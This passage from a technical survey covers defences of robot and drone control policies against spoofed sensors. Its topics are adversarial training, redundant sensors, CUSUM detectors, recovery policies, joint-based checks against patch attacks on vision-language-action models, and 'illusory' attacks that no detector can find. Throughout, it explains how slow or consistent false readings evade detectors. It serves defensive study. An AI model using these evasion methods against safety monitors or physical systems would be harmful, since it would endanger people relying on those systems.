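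The bound doesn't explain the transformer's success, because it applies to a policy that uses one observation at a time. It also assumes that failures are independent of the robot's state. An attacker would break that assumption, for example by cutting off the GPS just as the drone approaches a wall. In *Admissable*, Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) studied an adversary that chooses which readings to hide. On three simulated robots, policies trained against this adversary withstood it better than policies trained with readings missing at random.

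Even that adversary only hides information. A spoofed sensor gives believable readings with nothing to mark them as false, so the policy has to infer which readings to ignore.

### Whether memory helps by itself

Memory without such training can fail badly. Kalra and colleagues attacked LSTM-GMM, a recurrent policy trained only on unspoofed demonstrations, and it never lifted the cube under attack. Their attack added the same pattern to every frame, so the policy's memory had no jump to detect. The result shows that memory alone is not enough, but it doesn't show whether memory would help against an attack that creates inconsistencies.

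Zhang and colleagues provided a better test in 2021 by training policies with and without memory, each with and without a learned attacker. The table shows how much each change raised the lowest return across their six types of attack.

| Robot | Adding memory, ordinary training | Adding memory, training against an attacker | Adding the attacker, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 148 | 248 | 340 |
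| Walker2d | 173 | 1,006 | 1,127 |
| Ant | 359 | 683 | 905 |
| HalfCheetah | −226 | 315 | 2,830 |

On all four robots, memory helped more when the policy had trained against an attacker. Memory raised the return by an average of 563 with that training and 114 without it. Training against an attacker raised the return more than memory did, by an average of 1,301 for policies with no memory. Returns varied between episodes by more than some of these gains, so the pattern across the robots is more reliable than any single figure.

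Memory alone gave small gains on three of the four robots, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a recurrent policy without robust training "cannot improve robustness" is slightly too strong. But the gains from memory may be overstated, because the proof that a learned attacker can find the worst attack covers only policies without memory. A better attacker might do more damage to the recurrent policies.

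The likely reason is that, as in ordinary training generally, the GPS position always agrees with the distance flown when no sensor is spoofed, so a policy gets no extra reward for comparing them. Memory makes the comparison possible, but the policy is unlikely to learn it until training includes readings that disagree.

A designer can also build this comparison into the agent. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer (2026) uses agents that learn a model of their environment and reject sensor input that is too surprising given the model's predictions. In driving simulations, this preserved performance under several types and levels of noise, with one or more faulty sensors. Noise is an easier test than spoofing, though, because it isn't designed to match the model's predictions.

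## Redundant sensors, consistency checks and recovery

A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and protect the sensor readings before they reach it. This requires sensors whose readings can disagree with a false one, and a safe response when they disagree.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors a linear system can have before no estimator can recover its exact state. Without noise, an estimator can recover the state despite q false sensors if the system stays observable after losing any 2q sensors, meaning that the remaining readings, collected over time, fit only one state.

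The number is 2q because the attacker can choose which q sensors to falsify. If two states produce different readings on only 2q sensors, an attacker can falsify half of those sensors when the first state is true and the other half when the second is true, so that the readings are identical in both cases. No estimator can then tell the states apart. If every pair of states differs on more than 2q sensors, the true state contradicts at most q readings and every other state contradicts more than q, so the estimator can pick the state that contradicts the fewest.

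For example, three sensors measure a drone's position along a line, each with an error of up to 0.1 metres, and they read 10.0, 10.1 and 15.0. If at most one sensor is false, the drone must be near 10 metres, because the two sensors that agree can't both be wrong. Taking the middle value gives 10.1, while averaging would give 11.7. But if an attacker could control two sensors, the drone could also be near 15 metres, with both false sensors reading about 10. A majority vote would then reject the only correct reading. Tolerating two false position sensors takes five sensors.

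However, the number of sensors alone doesn't determine how many false ones a drone can tolerate. A drone with two GPS receivers and three speed sensors also has five, but removing both receivers leaves only speeds, which don't reveal where the drone started. That drone can't tolerate even one false GPS receiver, because if its receivers disagree by a constant 5 metres from the start, the speed readings fit both positions.

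Finding the false sensors can also take a lot of computation. With 20 sensors, 5 of them false, there are 15,504 possible sets of false sensors. Fawzi and his co-authors describe the estimator that corrects the most false sensors as computationally hard, and propose a faster approximation that worked well in their simulations. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes later work by Pajic and colleagues that allows for noise and timing errors. When readings are noisy, a small falsification can still go undetected, as a third reading of 10.2 would in the example. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) derives similar conditions for attackers who also falsify the commands to the motors.

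Fawzi and his co-authors also proved that if some control law can stabilise a linear system despite false readings from q sensors, then an estimator exists that can recover the system's state despite those readings. A more capable controller therefore can't make up for having too few uncompromised sensors.

### When one signal deceives several sensors

Outvoting false readings works only if the attacker can't reach most of the sensors. A counterfeit satellite signal can reach every GPS receiver on a drone, so three receivers reading 15.0, 15.1 and 15.0 could outvote a camera-based estimate that correctly reads 10.0. This is a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several parts meant to back each other up. The extra cameras that may have helped the robot models in *Phantom Menace* have the same weakness if one bright light can blind them all.

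In *SpecGuard* (2024), Dash and colleagues argue that redundancy is not a sufficient defence for vehicles because physical attacks can compromise the redundant sensors too. One of their test drones carried 12 sensors of only six kinds, including three gyroscopes, three accelerometers and three magnetometers. If one sound disturbs all three gyroscopes, q is 3, not 1. A designer should therefore count the separate signals an attacker would have to falsify rather than the devices.

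Sensors that work on different physical principles are harder to spoof at the same time. Dash and colleagues limit their threat model to attacks on a single sensor because they consider it difficult to interfere with several at once on a moving vehicle. Their reasoning is more convincing for a GPS receiver and a camera than for three identical gyroscopes side by side.

### How a residual detector works

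A residual detector monitors the residual, r, which is the actual reading minus the reading predicted from the last state estimate and command. A Kalman filter uses the same difference to correct its state estimate.

The simplest consistency check raises an alarm whenever one residual exceeds a threshold. If residuals without spoofing follow a normal distribution and the drone takes ten readings a second, a threshold of three standard deviations causes a false alarm about every 37 seconds. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduces that to about one every two days, but also lets an attacker cause residuals two-thirds larger without triggering an alarm.

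A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, also catches smaller errors that persist. After each reading, it updates a running sum S:

S ← max(0, S + |r| − d)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance d is somewhat larger than the average size of a residual when no sensor is spoofed, so S usually stays near zero. Suppose that average is 0.3 metres, d is 0.5 and h is 2, and the state estimator adds half of each residual to its position estimate. The table shows what happens, if we ignore noise, when an attacker keeps the residual constant.

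| Residual at each reading | Change in S per reading | Alarm | Error in the position estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | +4.5 | 1st reading | 2.5 m at the alarm |
| 0.9 m | +0.4 | 6th reading | 2.7 m at the alarm |
| 0.6 m | +0.1 | 21st reading | 6.3 m at the alarm |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Never | 15 m after 60 readings |

The slowest attack does the most damage because the prediction follows the estimate, which follows the false readings. The attacker can hold the residual at 0.5 metres just by keeping the false position slightly ahead of the estimate.

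Reducing d to 0.4 would catch that attack at the 21st reading, after 5.25 metres of error. But d would then be closer to the average residual without an attack, so ordinary noise would trigger more false alarms. Raising h to 4 would reduce false alarms, but the 0.6-metre attack would cause 12.3 metres of error before it was detected.

Capability can help here. A more accurate model of the drone's motion makes residuals smaller when there is no attack, so the designer can lower d without causing more false alarms. If d falls to 0.2 metres, the largest residual that never triggers an alarm shifts the estimate by 6 metres over 60 readings, down from 15 metres. The attacker has to go more slowly but can still cause a large error over time.

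Designers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on attack-free data, but to measure how often it misses attacks they need to know what attacks to expect. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) tuned a CUSUM detector to a false-positive rate below 5% but assumed that it would miss 30% of attacks.

### Replacing the suspicious observation

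After an alarm, a drone still needs a way to keep flying. It could land at once instead, but Dash and colleagues point out that it may come down in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands. Ignoring all sensors and relying on predictions works only briefly, because the predictions drift.

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) tried to repair the observation instead. They trained two recurrent networks and left the policy's parameters unchanged. The detector learns to reconstruct sequences of unattacked observations and raises an alarm when any component of its reconstruction differs too much from the input. The denoiser learns to turn attacked observations back into unattacked ones, and its output reaches the policy only after an alarm. They created the denoiser's training attacks by altering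 recorded observations, so no robot had to act on false readings during training.

The table shows average returns for five simulated robots with policies trained with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The attacker is a learned adversary trained without information about the defence.

| Robot | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | Clean, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 267 | 2,814 | 3,506 |
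| Walker2d | 187 | 4,772 | 4,712 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,017 | 8,174 | 8,935 |
| Ant | −893 | 2,809 | 5,804 |
| Humanoid | 585 | 5,130 | 5,438 |

Across these policies and five others trained with PPO, the defence preserved 91% to 100% of the clean return. Xiong and colleagues call the results comparable to those of policies trained against a learned attacker, because the defence had the better worst-case result in 5 of 10 comparisons. But in four of those five, the defence was protecting a TD3 policy, while the adversarially trained policies used PPO. When both used PPO, the defence had the better worst-case result on only one of five robots.

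Xiong and colleagues then repeated the attacks, giving the attacker full knowledge of the detector and denoiser. The return fell by up to 28% compared with the attacks that ignored the defence, but it rose in 23 of 40 cases. Since the attacker could always have reused the old attack, the rises show that the search for a stronger attack often failed, and the true worst-case return may be lower than the paper reports. The researchers attribute the difficulty of this search partly to randomness in the two networks.

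### Recovering without breaking the mission's rules

A drone can survive an attack and still fly into forbidden airspace. SpecGuard therefore trains a recovery policy to obey the mission's rules, such as staying at least 5 metres from obstacles and within 10 metres of the planned path. Dash and colleagues wrote 12 such rules in a formal language for conditions on signals over time, then turned each into a graded reward. For the 10-metre boundary, with the drone at distance x from its path, the reward has this form:

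reward = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − 10))), and 0 beyond 10 metres

With k = 1, the reward falls from 0.99 at 5 metres to 0.73 at 9 metres, so the policy learns to turn back before it crosses the line. Even without attacks, policies with an all-or-nothing reward broke rules at a rate of about 25%, while those with graded rewards broke none in the same test.

The preferred version of SpecGuard takes over only after an alarm. A separate diagnosis module identifies the false sensor, and SpecGuard reconstructs the affected part of the state from stored earlier states and a model of the vehicle's motion. The recovery policy uses this reconstruction to steer until the detector reports that the attack has ended. Training included an opponent that learned when and how strongly to attack.

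In simulation, Dash and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle got within 5 metres of its last waypoint. The violation rate is the share of the attacks' intended rule violations that occurred.

| Method and attack | Successful recoveries | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier methods, sudden attack | 46% | 66% |
| SpecGuard, sudden attack | 92.1% | 13.5% |
| Best earlier method, stealthy attack | 43% | 69.5% |
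| SpecGuard, stealthy attack | 90.4% | 14.8% |

SpecGuard caused no collisions under sudden attacks, even when recovery failed. In tests on two real vehicles, with 20 missions each, the drone recovered in 90% of missions and the ground rover in all of them. These attacks used software to alter the sensor signal rather than a transmitter or loudspeaker.

The threat model assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the vehicle's hardware and software. However, the test attacks used preset biases that were constant, rising or falling, so they don't show what an attacker could do by optimising the bias against the recovery policy. Recovery also depends on the detector, because if a slow drift goes unnoticed for a minute, the stored states that SpecGuard treats as trustworthy may already be false.

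### Working out which sensor is false

Discarding only the false sensor preserves the information from the others. Andersson and Dán do this with a map showing which sensors contribute to each part of the state estimate. In a simplified version of their test system, a cart balancing a pole, a wheel encoder contributes to position and speed, a camera to position and pole angle, and an inertial sensor to speed and angular speed.

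Suppose each sensor has a 10% prior chance of being under attack, and the detector raises alarms for position and speed only. An attack on the wheel encoder would affect exactly those two. An attack on the camera would probably also have affected the angle, and one on the inertial sensor would probably also have affected the angular speed. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 91% that the encoder is under attack and about 6% for each of the other sensors. The system can then switch off the encoder and recompute its recent estimates without it.

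When the alarms leave doubt about whether a sensor is being spoofed, the controller can test it. It computes one state estimate with the suspect sensor and one without, then chooses the push on the cart that makes their predictions differ most. The push must be safe under both estimates. This works only if the effect of a push depends on the state. Otherwise, the push changes both predictions equally and doesn't help show which estimate is right.

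Andersson and Dán ran 50 simulations for each attack scenario. In every scenario longer than a half-second attack on the encoder, the pole fell in all runs with every baseline method. One baseline ignored all sensors after an alarm and received an exact signal when the attack ended, but its predictions drifted too far. The new method failed much less often, particularly when it used experimental pushes. When an attack on the encoder ended while another attack continued, these pushes let the method determine sooner that the encoder was no longer under attack.

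The attacker didn't know about the defence, since every attack added fixed biases at fixed times. The method also needed simulated attacks to learn when an experiment was worthwhile, and it never ran an experiment when Andersson and Dán tuned it only on data without attacks. All the tests used a conventional controller, so they don't show how a learned policy would respond as its sensors switched on and off.

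### Checking a camera against the robot's joints

Robot arms already have a second source of information in proprioception. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use it to check the camera. They observed that adversarial patches that work across many tasks disrupt the visual features a model uses to recognise its own arm. Some suppress the real arm's features, and others create the features of an arm where there is none.

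The check compares two estimates of where the arm is in the image:

1. The joint measurements, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration determine where the arm should appear.
2. The model's own visual features show which parts of the image resemble the arm more than the background, based on clean training images.
3. If the arm-like features lie too far from the expected position, the system raises an alarm.
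4. It then finds the image regions that contribute most to the mismatch and blocks them one by one until the mismatch falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit.

The method doesn't retrain the model. Wang and colleagues tested it in simulation with OpenVLA and π0, two of the vision-language-action models discussed earlier. The table shows success rates, averaged over four task suites, for two of their attacks.

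| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defended | π0, no defence | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% | 92% | 92% |
| Patch that suppresses the arm's features | 2% | 62% | 21% | 89% |
| Image of a second robot arm | 4% | 60% | 45% | 83% |

The second arm looks natural, so five defences that used only the image were poor at telling attacked frames from clean ones. Their average scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The joint-based check, which uses an independent sensor, scored 0.97 with OpenVLA and 0.95 with π0, because the measured joints didn't match an arm in the position shown in the image.

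A real robot arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 clean trials. A patch reduced this to 5 of 20, and the defence, which detected the attack in all 20 defended trials, raised it to 16 of 20. The improvement from 5 to 16 is too large to attribute to chance, but 20 trials are too few to show whether the defended arm still does worse than an unattacked one.

In the tests on a real arm, the attacker didn't know about the defence. Wang and colleagues tested defence-aware patches only in simulation, with OpenVLA and one task suite. When they optimised a patch to avoid detection, it either remained detectable or did little more damage than random noise. Both versions came from the same attack method, so a different method might find a better balance between damage and stealth.

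The defence can also miss some attacks that a better search probably wouldn't help it catch. A patch that makes the model mistake one object for another needn't affect how the arm looks, so the two estimates of the arm's position would still agree. The check also assumes that nobody has tampered with the joint measurements. An attacker who could falsify those as well could make them match a false image.

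### False readings that no detector can find

An attacker who controls everything the policy observes can remove every inconsistency. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attacks are undetectable from observations alone. The attacker invents a starting state, simulates how the world would respond to the policy's real actions, and feeds the policy the simulated observations. These observations are consistent with an ordinary flight somewhere other than the drone's real location.

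Suppose a drone flies to its landing pad from either 5 metres north or 5 metres south, equally often. An attacker adds 10 metres to its reported northward position when it starts in the south and subtracts 10 metres when it starts in the north. The drone still appears to start on each side equally often, and every reported movement matches its commands. But when it starts 5 metres south, it flies another 5 metres south and lands 10 metres from the pad.

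If false and genuine observations have exactly the same statistics, so do the results of any calculation on them. A detector with a 3% false-alarm rate therefore raises an alarm in 3% of attacked flights. A larger network, a longer memory, more reasoning or more flights can't change this. Nor can test control inputs, because the simulation that generates the false observations responds to them as the real drone would.

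A perfect attack of this kind requires several conditions:

- The attacker controls every observation that could reveal the difference, including any reward signal, from the first step. An attack that starts in mid-flight might cause a visible jump.
- The attacker sees the policy's actions and can predict the world's response to them, including its normal randomness.
- A false history exists that is as common as an honest one but leads to a worse real outcome. If the drone always started south of the pad, a northern starting position would give the attack away.
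- The policy's success depends on its observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues give an example in which a fixed sequence of moves always reaches the goal, so no false observation can stop it.

Researchers built perfect attacks for four simulated control tasks by exploiting symmetries such as the one between north and south. They also trained a more flexible attacker, penalising it for observations that didn't fit the world's normal behaviour. A detector with a 3% false-positive rate caught ordinary observation attacks almost every time but rarely caught this one. Ten participants also spotted the ordinary attacks but could not reliably distinguish videos of the flexible attack from unattacked ones, although a group that small could have missed a modest difference.

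Attacks that avoid detection do less damage. On a normalised scale of lost return, an ordinary learned attack scored 87%, the flexible attack 67% and the perfect attack 57%. A detector therefore has some value even if it never catches an attacker, because an attacker trying to avoid it has to use less harmful observations. Adversarial training did not help against the perfect attack, which scored 65% against policies trained that way.

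An independent sensor can break the first condition. If the GPS places the drone over the pad but an unspoofed downward camera shows grass, the two readings form a combination that normal flights don't produce. The sensor has to reveal the relevant difference, though. Even an unspoofed barometer wouldn't help detect a sideways error, because it measures height. Franzmeyer and colleagues found the same with the cart and pole, where an unspoofed observation of the pole was more useful than one of the cart.

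Authentication can also help, by attaching to each signal or message a code that an attacker can't forge. The code proves where a message came from but not that its content is true. For instance, a camera can sign its images, but the signature would still be valid if someone projected a false scene onto the lens. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals, so a delayed copy of a genuine signal could mislead it.

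The policy also has to learn to use the trustworthy channel, which ordinary training doesn't reward. In the cart-and-pole tests, adversarial training taught policies to rely on the unspoofed reading during an attack.
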